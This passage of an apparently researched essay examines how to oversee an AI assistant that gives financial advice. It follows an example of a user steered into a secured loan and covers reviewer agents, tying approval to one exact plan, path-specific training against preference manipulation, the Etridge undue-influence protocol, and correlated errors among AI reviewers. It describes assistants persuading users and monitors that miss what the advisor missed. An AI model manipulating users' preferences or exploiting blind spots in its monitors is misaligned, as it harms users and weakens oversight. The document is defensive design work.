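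### When the advisor produced the authorisation

Both reviewers check an action against what the user has authorised, and Ana has authorised the loan.

A reviewer like Claude Code's could take her yes at face value, because it wouldn't see the question she was answering or any record of who suggested the loan. One like Codex's could see that the assistant had suggested it. But it would also read the assistant's case for the loan, and its policy lets it approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

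Removing the advisor's words from the reviewer's input does not remove their influence, because they have already shaped what Ana wrote.

Anthropic encountered a similar problem in Claude Code, where the main agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent and give it instructions. A reviewer watching only the subagent would treat those instructions as the user's, so anything the main agent had decided on its own would look authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still tell that the agent chose it. In Ana's case the instruction passes through a person, but the system should similarly record who proposed the loan when the proposal first appears.

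Neither company reports testing a case in which the assistant had first persuaded the user. Anthropic drew its 52 real cases from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any bad plan that an employee accepted and nobody questioned. OpenAI measured its 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved, so a reviewer that repeated the users' mistakes would also score well.

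### Tying approval to the request and to one plan

To repair this, the executor can compare the plan with Ana's original request and accept approval only for one exact plan. The procedure could work like this:

1. The system stores Ana's first message before the advisor replies, in a place the advisor cannot edit.
2. The advisor hands over the plan as a list of terms: the lender, amount, interest rate, length, security, fees and declared income. It does not pass on its argument for the plan.
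3. The executor lists the terms that go beyond the first message, here the security on her home and the 15 extra years of debt.
4. Because of those additions, her earlier yes doesn't count. The executor holds the plan until she has considered it outside the conversation that produced it.
5. If she approves, the executor ties her approval to those exact terms, for one application and a limited time.
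6. Just before submitting, it compares the form with the approved terms and stops if anything has changed.

Suppose the lender's final offer is 7.4% instead of 7%. Ana's monthly payment would rise only from about £465 to £480, but she would repay about £3,500 more in total, so the executor has to ask again. It would also stop if the advisor had raised her declared income to improve her chances.

Codex already does something similar on a small scale. When a user overrides a refusal, the override covers one retry of that exact action, and OpenAI still sends the retry through the reviewer, which can refuse again.

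Requiring exact approval for every action would bring back approval fatigue. For routine work, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConLeash, a program that lets users approve a range of actions. It describes each action by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. A later action runs without a prompt if all four fall within a range the user has approved. On 984 recorded sequences of tool use, ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. On real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such cases, a slightly lower rate.

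ConLeash accepts the user's consent as given, so a persuasive advisor could get Ana to approve too wide a range. But it lets users set rules that no later approval can override. Ana could forbid borrowing against her home before she asks about her monthly costs, when no advisor is arguing for the loan.

The original request is not always the better guide. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then tells it to disregard this and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should obey. Ana might not have known that secured loans existed, and learning about one is a good reason to change her plans. An executor that rejected everything beyond the first message would make advice useless, so a mismatch should lead to a hold rather than a refusal.

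Even exact approval ensures only that Ana gets the loan she agreed to. Half an hour of one-sided conversation may still have persuaded her to agree.

### Training an advisor that gains nothing from changing the user

Those checks come after the advisor has influenced Ana. A developer could also try to remove the advisor's incentive to influence her. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method for this. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's preferences meet both criteria. The method stops rewarding the agent for changing those preferences, rather than trying to define the right ones.

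An agent has an incentive to control preferences if its actions can change them and the changed preferences affect its reward. In simplified notation, let a be an action and Z_a the user's preferences after it. Let ā be a neutral default action and Z_ā the preferences she would have had after that instead. The two ways of scoring the action are:

Ordinary score = U(a, Z_a)

Path-specific score = U(a, Z_ā)

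U is the expected reward. The path-specific score still includes the action's other effects, but it is calculated as if the user's preferences had developed under the default.

Suppose Ana would rate cheaper insurance at 6 out of 10 whatever the advisor does. She would rate the loan at 3 with her present preferences, but at 9 after a conversation that made her comfortable with debt. Ordinary training favours the conversation and the loan, because 9 is higher than the insurance's 6. If the default is a plain list of options that leaves her preferences as they are, the path-specific score for the loan is 3, so the insurance scores higher.

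The advisor can still respond to changes it did not cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the shortcut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with the path-specific score takes the long way round, but uses the shortcut if the person has already fallen in. Similarly, if a pay rise made Ana more relaxed about borrowing, her advisor could take that into account.

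They also tried the method in a simulated recommender system, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. But it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is only safe if the agent's unintended side effects are mild, a condition the paper calls stability. Ana's attitude to debt may not meet this condition, because a clear and honest explanation of the loan could also make her more comfortable with borrowing.

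Z_ā, the preferences she would have had otherwise, is also difficult to estimate. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally aren't enough, so the developer needs further assumptions or a good simulation. Simulating how someone's view of debt develops over half an hour is much harder than simulating clicks on articles.

Later work by Carroll and colleagues identifies problems with two simpler approaches. The first rewards the system only for immediate results. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, such a system would leave Bob alone because he dislikes the first exposure, but short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. The second trains the system on a fixed model of the user's initial preferences, which is one of the approximations Farquhar and colleagues use. A therapy chatbot trained this way could keep encouraging unhealthy habits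 of thought that a user endorsed at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

Developers could make a cruder change today by not rewarding the advisor for completed applications. That would remove one incentive to push the loan, but an advisor trained on user ratings would still be rewarded for telling Ana not to worry.

### What separation costs

Separate checks take time. In Parallax, the fixed rules take under a millisecond, while the classifier and the second language model each take about two seconds. A two-second delay hardly matters for a loan application, but it would add 24 minutes in total to the 720 reviews in OpenAI's example if they ran one after another. ConLeash adds only about 8 milliseconds per action because it checks most actions against rules without calling a model.

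A checker that sees less of the conversation also makes different mistakes. Of the 18 legitimate actions that Parallax blocked under its strict setting, four were commands that the second model could not interpret without context. Anthropic accepts that its reviewer can't tell whether an agent looked up the name of a job or invented it. If Ana told the advisor that she plans to sell her house next year, an executor that can't see the conversation would not know, and she would have to repeat it. The advisor could pass on such facts, but it would then choose which ones to leave out.

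Some work has to be done twice. Sowietzki and colleagues compared their design with an existing method in which a cheap model attempts the whole task, checks its own answer and passes doubtful cases to a stronger model. On the software problems, the existing method cost $59.68 and solved 52%, while using the stronger model from the start cost $45.90 and solved 62%. Ana's executor would have to read her payslips and the lender's terms for itself, because if it relied on the advisor's figures it would repeat any mistakes in them.

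People seem willing to keep using a separate reviewer that rarely interrupts them. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed, is now in this mode. Holding Ana's loan would disrupt her far more, and she would probably tolerate such a hold only a few times a year.

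## Commissioning independent human advice: a model from lending law

An executor that holds Ana's application needs a way to decide when to release it. English law has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a wife agrees to put up the family home as security for her husband's business debts and the bank knows that he may have pressured or misled her. Her signature may be weak evidence that she chose freely, so the courts expect the bank to make sure a solicitor has advised her before it relies on that signature.

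The main authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had given a lender a charge over her interest in her home, which let the lender seek possession if her husband or his company failed to pay. In seven, the lender was trying to enforce the charge, and the wife argued that her husband had obtained her signature by *undue influence*. In the eighth, the wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

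Undue influence is the misuse of influence over someone, so that her consent can't fairly count as her free choice. It includes threats, and also cases where she trusts another person to look after her affairs and he puts his own interests first. Since 1807, judges have asked what produced the person's intention, which is also the right question to ask about Ana's agreement.

### What puts a lender "on inquiry"

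Lawyers say that certain facts put a lender "on inquiry". A wife's offer to guarantee her husband's debts is enough by itself. So is a similar offer from a husband, an unmarried partner, a daughter or an employee, as long as the relationship with the borrower is not a commercial one. The bank does not need to know whether the couple live together or whether she trusts him with money. Once on inquiry, the bank has to take steps that make a wrong less likely. The phrase is misleading, because the bank doesn't have to investigate anything.

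Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, had practical reasons for not requiring proof of actual influence. A bank can't observe what happens between a couple at home. Most wives in this position are not victims, and many would resent questions about their marriage. Solicitors are poorly equipped to find the answers and would have to charge for the work. But any bank official can tell from the paperwork that one person is guaranteeing another's debts.

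Meeting the low trigger doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong. To escape the charge, a wife still has to prove that her husband wronged her, and the Lords thought most such guarantees have an ordinary explanation, since the family often lives off the husband's business. Mrs Etridge lost her appeal because the trial judge had found no undue influence. Similarly, an executor could put Ana's loan on hold without proof that the assistant manipulated her.

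### What the bank and the solicitor must do

A bank on inquiry can itself explain the risks to the wife, but banks prefer to leave this to a solicitor. In that case, the bank contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it needs written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from disputing the charge later. It asks her to name the solicitor and waits for her own reply.

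The bank then sends the solicitor the purpose of the loan, the husband's existing debts and overdraft limit, the new amount and terms, and a copy of any written application. If the husband won't let the bank share this information, the transaction can't go ahead. If the bank suspects that he has misled his wife, it must tell the solicitor the reasons for its suspicion.

The solicitor meets the wife in person, without her husband, and avoids technical language. Lord Nicholls set out a core minimum for the advice:

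1. **The documents and their consequences.** She could lose her home and might even become bankrupt.
2. **The seriousness of the risk.** The solicitor covers the size and terms of the loan, whether the bank could increase it without asking her, what the property is worth, and what else could repay the debt.
3. **The choice.** The decision is hers alone, and she needs to know how much her husband already owes in order to make it.
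4. **Whether she wishes to proceed.** She may prefer the solicitor to negotiate, for example for a limit on her liability. He confirms nothing to the bank without her authority.

The solicitor does not have to approve of the transaction. He should tell her if he thinks it is unwise, but she may sign anyway. He should refuse to act further only if someone is very obviously doing her a grievous wrong. The Court of Appeal would have required him to satisfy himself that she was free from improper influence, and to stop acting if she insisted on a transaction he could not sensibly recommend. The Lords rejected this for ordinary cases, because competent adults are entitled to decide for themselves whether to make a financially unwise choice.

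This leaves a gap, since a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone's influence. Lord Nicholls accepted this. Lord Scott thought that in an ordinary case the bank needs good reason to believe only that the wife understands the nature and effect of what she is signing. Lord Hobhouse objected that understanding is only a first step, because the law of undue influence protects people who can understand a document but whose will is open to pressure.

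Lord Hobhouse has the stronger argument where an AI system has shaped the decision. A good adviser can give Ana the figures and options she is missing. It is much less certain that an hour of advice would restore the alarm she would have felt about borrowing against her house before her conversation with the AI.

### How advice became a certificate

Several of the wives had received almost no advice. Mrs Wallace said she spent three or four minutes at most with a solicitor the bank had instructed. He witnessed her signature and wrote on the charge that he had explained it to her. No court had yet tested her account, but the Lords held that she had an arguable defence because he had never been her solicitor.

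Mrs Etridge's solicitor also certified an explanation he never gave. His firm was acting for her husband on the house purchase and for the bank on its charge. The bank could still rely on the certificate, because it believed the firm was advising her and had no reason to think otherwise. She sued the firm and won £2, since the judge found that she would have signed even after a full explanation.

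Mrs Harris's bank asked her husband's solicitors to confirm that she had received independent advice, and noticed only months later that it had no such confirmation. When it asked again, a partner at the firm doubted that anyone had advised her independently. Mrs Moore's husband persuaded her to sign a blank mortgage application, then entered the name of a solicitor who, she says, never acted for her. An AI assistant that fills in forms could easily name an adviser who never acted for the user.

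A certificate protected the bank whether or not the advice was any good, so the bank had little reason to check it. This is still largely true under the 2001 rules, which let a bank assume that the wife's solicitor has done the job properly unless it knows facts that should make it doubt this. Many of these guarantees had no upper limit, and Lord Hobhouse suggested that this was one such fact. A competent adviser would have told a private client to refuse an unlimited guarantee, so a bank that receives one should ask itself whether the wife had independent advice at all.

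The Lords also allowed one solicitor to advise both husband and wife if there is no conflict of interest. Lord Nicholls recognised that a wife might hold back in front of her husband's solicitor, who might put her interests second without realising it. But he gave more weight to the cost of a separate solicitor and the value of one who already knows the family. Allowing a shared solicitor is the weakest part of the scheme. Separation was evidently practicable, since by 1988 National Westminster Bank was instructing its managers to ensure that the witnessing solicitor was not also acting for the borrower, although it accepted a partner in the same firm.

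The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, advises more caution in its guidance *Undue influence*. It says a borrower's solicitor should not advise the guarantor if there is a real possibility that the right advice would be not to sign. It attributes many negligence claims to solicitors who treated this work as little more than a formality, and it does not think the 2001 decision has reduced the risk.

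### The 2025 extension to joint loans

The 2001 rules normally do not cover joint loans, because both borrowers stand to benefit. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned a loan that was partly for both borrowers and partly for one of them. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner, Mr Bishop, remortgaged their home for £384,000 in 2013. The bank understood that the money would pay off an existing mortgage and buy a property for the couple to let. It also required £39,500 of the loan to go towards Mr Bishop's car finance and credit card.

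The County Court found that she had acted under Mr Bishop's undue influence. But it also held that nothing had put the bank on inquiry, and the High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole and decided, as a matter of "fact and degree", that it served the couple's joint purposes.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. If more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays off one borrower's debts, and the lender can see this from the proposed transaction, the lender is on inquiry and must follow the full procedure. In this case about a tenth of the loan was enough. Lady Simler reasoned that taking on someone else's debt is no less risky when the same loan also pays for something shared. She also thought lenders should not have to grade the risk in each case.

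3VB (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, expects lenders to need the advice procedure more often under the clearer test, though it sees some remaining uncertainty. *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, by the law firm Linklaters, predicts more work for banks when they take on new loans. The bank had argued that a wider rule would damage the mortgage market and make borrowing more expensive, but the court did not accept this, according to Excello Law's *Residential Loans*.

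Many AI plans are similarly mixed. Suppose Ana had asked for a loan to combine her debts, and the assistant had added her home as security. Under a fact-and-degree test, the assistant could argue that the plan was hers overall. Under the Supreme Court's approach, one significant term from the assistant would be enough to trigger the rule. But the lending rule covers only a narrow class of transactions, whereas assistants add something to nearly every plan, so an executor also needs to apply the triage tests for stakes and reversibility.

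### A procedure for AI-originated plans

In Ana's case, the assistant takes the husband's place, the executor takes the bank's, and an independent reviewer takes the solicitor's. The procedure could work like this:

1. **Trigger.** The record shows that the assistant introduced a significant part of the plan, and triage has marked the plan as serious. The assistant cannot cancel the trigger by giving a good explanation.
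2. **Direct contact.** The executor tells Ana why it has stopped and what the review is for, through a channel that the assistant can't read or write to. If the assistant manages her email, it could call the message a formality and draft her answer, so a phone call would be safer.
3. **Choice of reviewer.** Ana chooses from a professional register or a panel that the assistant's provider does not control. The reviewer earns nothing extra if the loan goes ahead.
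4. **Brief.** The executor sends the reviewer Ana's first message, her payslips, a list of her debts and the lender's terms. It obtains the documents from their original sources and leaves out the assistant's argument, which could anchor the reviewer.
5. **Meeting.** The reviewer talks to Ana without the assistant and covers the four topics in the core minimum, along with the options that the assistant left out.
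6. **Record.** The reviewer gives Ana a full written note. The executor receives a shorter confirmation with the terms reviewed, the topics covered, the length of the meeting and her decision, and it may submit only those terms.

The shorter confirmation keeps Ana's reasons private, but it could become as empty as the one in Mrs Wallace's case. To prevent this, the executor could ask Ana two questions that a real meeting would have covered, such as how much she will repay in total and what happens if she misses payments. It could also reject a confirmation that follows a four-minute meeting. Mrs Harris's bank overlooked a missing confirmation for months, but software can refuse to proceed until the confirmation arrives.

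### Ana's meeting

Lord Scott suggested that a solicitor should begin by finding out what the client thinks she is agreeing to. Ana might say that the loan saves her £780 a month, which is true but incomplete. The reviewer would then cover these points.

| Minimum content | What Ana needs to hear |
|---|---|
| Documents and consequences | The new lender could take her home if she falls behind. The application also states her income, which she should check herself. |
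| Seriousness of the risk | She would repay about £112,000 instead of £75,000 and be in debt for 20 years instead of five. They discuss what she would do if she lost her job. |
| Choice | Her yes to the assistant does not commit her. She could try cheaper insurance, her existing lenders or a free debt adviser first. |
| Whether to proceed | She can accept the loan, drop it or ask for different terms. |

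The last row matters because the assistant asked Ana only whether to go ahead. If the lender offered the same 7% over ten years, for instance, she would pay about £697 a month and £83,600 in total. That would still cut her monthly payments by nearly £550, at an extra cost of about £9,000 instead of £37,000, though her home would still be at risk.

She may still want the 20-year loan, perhaps because her income is uncertain and she needs the lowest payment. The reviewer can advise against it, but the executor should then submit the application.

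### Where the comparison fails

The objective trigger suits AI advice better than the legal test for setting a transaction aside. That test requires proof of undue influence, which implies that someone behaved improperly. Courts are wary of the husband because he has an interest in the loan and may put his own interests before his wife's. Ana's assistant will not receive the money and may have steered her by accident, so a user who had to prove undue influence would often fail.

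The assistant's role may be closer to that of a solicitor or doctor. The law presumes that these advisers have influence over their clients, so a client does not have to prove that she trusted her adviser. Even then, a court asks for an explanation only if the transaction is unusual enough to need one, so a client can pay a reasonable fee or leave a small gift without raising suspicion.

A wife may also have reasons to sign that Ana lacks, because she shares in her husband's fortunes, but she may know nothing about his debts. Ana knows her own debts, but the assistant chose which options and figures she saw, so her reviewer has to discuss alternatives that Lord Nicholls's minimum does not expressly include.

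Unlike a couple's talk at home, conversations with an assistant also leave a transcript. But manipulative wording does not reliably show how much someone was influenced, so a transcript is a poor basis for deciding who needs advice. It would be more useful later, if Ana complained and an investigator needed to know what the assistant had told her.

A bank follows the procedure because it could lose its security if it doesn't. Ana's executor has no such incentive unless a law or contract penalizes its operator for skipping the review. The lending rule would not help Ana either, because she is borrowing to repay her own debts, which does not put her lender on inquiry.

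Advice costs too much for most decisions. The UK Supreme Court described the lender's part of the procedure as simple and inexpensive, but the Law Society estimates that proper advice takes several chargeable hours. At an assumed £250 an hour, three hours would cost Ana £750. If taking the wrong loan would cost her £37,000, the advice would be worth paying for if it had more than about a one-in-fifty chance of preventing that mistake.

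The court cases do not show how high that chance is, because wives who took advice and refused to sign had no charge to dispute in court. Mrs Etridge, whose case did reach court, would have signed whatever her solicitor told her.

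## Finding a reviewer whose errors differ from the advisor's

Independent advice from a person might cost Ana £750, so whoever runs her executor will be tempted to send the loan to a second AI model instead. That model protects her only if it flags bad plans that the advisor recommends. If both models judge a loan by its monthly payment, the second will approve it for the same reason the advisor recommended it.

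### How often two reviewers both miss a bad plan

A reviewer *misses* when it passes a plan that doesn't suit the user. The advisor counts as a reviewer here, because it has passed every plan it recommends. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of bad plans, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, they miss plans independently of each other, and if r is 1, they miss exactly the same ones. The share of bad plans that both miss is

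p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error p² of the time. If their misses have correlation r, this rises to p² + rp(1 − p). The added term is the covariance of their records. When a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each record has a variance of p(1 − p), and multiplying this by r gives the covariance.

Dividing the formula by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second reviewer misses a bad plan that the advisor has missed. This figure matters more for Ana, because the executor receives only plans that the advisor has recommended. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of bad plans.

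| Correlation r | Both miss, out of all bad plans | Second reviewer misses, out of the bad plans the advisor recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 0.77 | 16.3% | 82% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The second reviewer would catch 80% of bad plans when tested alone. If its errors had a correlation of 0.77 with the advisor's, it would catch only 18% of the bad plans that reach it from the advisor.

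For a panel of n reviewers with an average correlation of r between each pair, a standard formula gives the effective number of opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models whose errors correlate at r = 0.77 produce an average estimate about as precise as that of 1.2 independent reviewers. Adding more models hardly helps, since the equivalent number of independent reviewers can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.3.

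### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

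The study measures errors in probability forecasts, while the formula uses yes/no misses, and part of the correlation comes from how the study defines an error. If one forecaster answered 50% to every question and another answered 30%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because only the outcome would vary. The 0.77 therefore illustrates the effect of a high correlation but does not estimate how often two models would both pass a bad loan. The three models are also old by now.

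Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for another distortion. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly would be right together or wrong together 82% of the time. The measure takes the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most there could be:

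similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. If two models give yes/no verdicts and err equally often, the similarity calculated from only their final answers equals r.

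Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as most assistants are.

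*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These rates can't replace r in the formula, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong.

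The team also estimated what makes two models err alike. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. In the Helm data, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A deployer who switches to another company's best model may therefore lose more independence through the model's accuracy than they gain by changing companies. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

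When a model reviews an answer it didn't write, it tends to accept the mistakes it would have made itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check solutions to problems in logic, mathematics, general knowledge and science. Checking helped most when the solver and checker came from different model families, and least when a model checked its own work. Even across families, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that every checker was lenient towards its own errors. All of this evidence comes from models answering questions.

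Goel and colleagues saw the same effect in nine AI judges. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

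### Tests on newer models

Two studies measure errors in right-or-wrong verdicts, the kind of error the formula uses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better, using pairs with a known answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

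| Panel | Average r | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Spiro's three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Kohli's nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |

The three leading models in the second row were right on 92% of 400 pairs. With an error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. At r = 0.56 the formula gives 4.8%, about 7.4 times the independent rate, and Hossain and colleagues measured 7.7 times that rate. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the same models averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right on only 68%.

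Choosing a reviewer from a different company did not lower the correlation, which averaged 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

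Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, 0.07 on average, between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. The small models were also wrong far more often, on 34% of pairs compared with 11%. When two reviewers have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the share that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

By this formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with about 5.5% for two leading models. But the leading model and the small one would disagree on about 35% of pairs, compared with 11% for two leading models, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. A weak reviewer with unusual errors therefore adds a little protection but causes a lot of approval fatigue.

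### Why a closely related reviewer can still help

Some evidence suggests that even a reviewer from the same company is worth having. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent added to Jules, its programming agent. When a plan doesn't need a person's approval, the second agent criticises and refines it before Jules runs any code. Google reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%, but gives no method or sample size and doesn't say which model the second agent uses.

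This result is compatible with highly correlated errors. If Google means a relative reduction, the critic had to rescue only about one in ten failing tasks. A reviewer that misses 20% of faults could do that with a correlation of about 0.88, if Jules fixed every fault the reviewer caught and the reviewer caused no new ones. The second reviewer in the earlier table, at 0.77, would catch nearly twice as many. A reviewer with highly correlated errors is much less useful than its test score suggests, but it can still be worth a few seconds of computing time.

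A related reviewer also does a different job from the advisor, even if both run on the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that this helps because the reviewer can concentrate on one claim at a time, look up a source that the original attempt never opened, compare attempts that contradict each other, and follow checklists drawn from earlier failures. A second session of Ana's assistant could therefore notice that the application overstates her income. But if the assistant's focus on reducing the monthly payment comes from the model's training, the second session would be less likely to question whether that is the right thing to reduce.

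In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair may have done better more because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer than because it differs from Claude, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, found slightly fewer errors per review than a fresh session of Claude did. The study is a preprint by a single author, who discarded one set of reviews because their origin was doubtful and did not check by hand the program that matched reviews to errors.

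How much a reviewer helps also depends on what needs checking. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking mathematics and logic than from checking factual knowledge, where a checker needs to know much the same things as the solver. Any capable model can work out that Ana would repay £112,000. But the plan doesn't show whether another lender offers a cheaper loan, and a reviewer with no new source of information is as likely to overlook that possibility as the advisor was.

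### People who rely on the same assistant

A human reviewer's errors become more correlated with the advisor's if she asks the same assistant about the loan or works from its summary. Suppose she and the advisor each miss 20% of bad plans, with a correlation of 0.2, so that both miss 7.2%. If in half of her reviews she instead asks the advisor's model about the plan and accepts its answer, she misses everything the advisor missed in those reviews. Across all her reviews, both then miss 13.6% of bad plans, equivalent to a correlation of 0.6, although her own miss rate is still 20%.

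Sharing a summary can be just as damaging. If the assistant overstated Ana's income, every reviewer who takes the figure from its summary will miss the mistake, so their errors on that point will be perfectly correlated even if they reason independently.

Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but there was no clear effect once the analysis allowed for movement towards the truth. This is only weakly reassuring, because the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Ana's reviewer may be in more of a hurry, and so may be more likely to defer.

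People can also share a model's errors without consulting it. Before ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters were most biased on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learn common human mistakes from human writing. Ana's brother may judge a loan by its monthly payment even if he has never used an assistant. A debt adviser who has seen clients lose their homes is a better choice, because her experience has given her different information.

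In Kohli's rough comparison on three sets of sentence problems, ten human judgements were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority of the human judges defined the right answers. The people also worked without an AI assistant, so an executor that pays for human review should ask which AI tools the reviewer used and where she got her figures.

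### Choosing a reviewer by testing it

None of these studies tested reviewers on plans like Ana's, so a deployer has to measure how often its own advisor and a possible reviewer fail together. The procedure could work like this:

1. **Collect bad plans that the advisor recommends.** Some can come from complaints and from decisions that users later reversed. Experts can write others, each with a described user and a known fault, and the deployer keeps those that the advisor recommends. A hundred such plans give a rough estimate. If a reviewer misses 36 of them, its true miss rate probably lies between 27% and 46%.
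2. **Mix in good plans.** A reviewer that objects to everything never misses, but it is useless.
3. **Give every candidate the same cases.** Human candidates work with the tools and documents they would normally use, since a reviewer who would consult the assistant in practice should be free to do so in the test.
4. **Sort the joint misses by cause.** The causes indicate which kind of reviewer to try next.
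5. **Test the chosen reviewer again on new cases.** The winner among several candidates has usually had some luck. The deployer should also repeat the test when it changes either model.

To compare the result with published correlations, the deployer also needs the bad plans that the advisor rejected. In Song's counts, for example, Claude's review missed 94 of 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4's missed 86. If the misses were independent, the two reviews would have had about 54 misses in common. They had 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31.

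The fourth step determines whether to change the model, the information or the kind of expertise.

| What the joint misses have in common | Reviewer to try |
|---|---|
| Slips in arithmetic or in filling in forms | A fresh session of the same model, with a calculator and a checklist |
| A habit of judgement, such as comparing loans by monthly payment | A capable model from another family, if it does better on these cases |
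| Wrong or missing facts | A reviewer that gets the documents from their original sources and searches for alternatives |
| Poor understanding of what the plan would do to the user's life | A human specialist who works without the assistant |

For Ana's loan, the deployer would probably need both of the last two, because the assistant left out cheaper options and treated 15 more years of debt as a minor detail.

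Sorting by cause also guards against a misleading average. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together more often. The overall correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions got worse. A reviewer could have a low average correlation with Ana's advisor and still make the same errors about secured loans.

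If the deployer uses several reviewers, an objection from any of them should hold a serious plan. A majority vote would let three models that all miss the same problem overrule the one reviewer that caught it. On one of Kohli's sets of sentences, the nine-model vote was right 77.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 84.2%. But acting on any objection produces more false alarms. Three independent reviewers that each object to 5% of good plans would together hold about 14% of them.

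## Keeping human reviewers from anchoring on the plan

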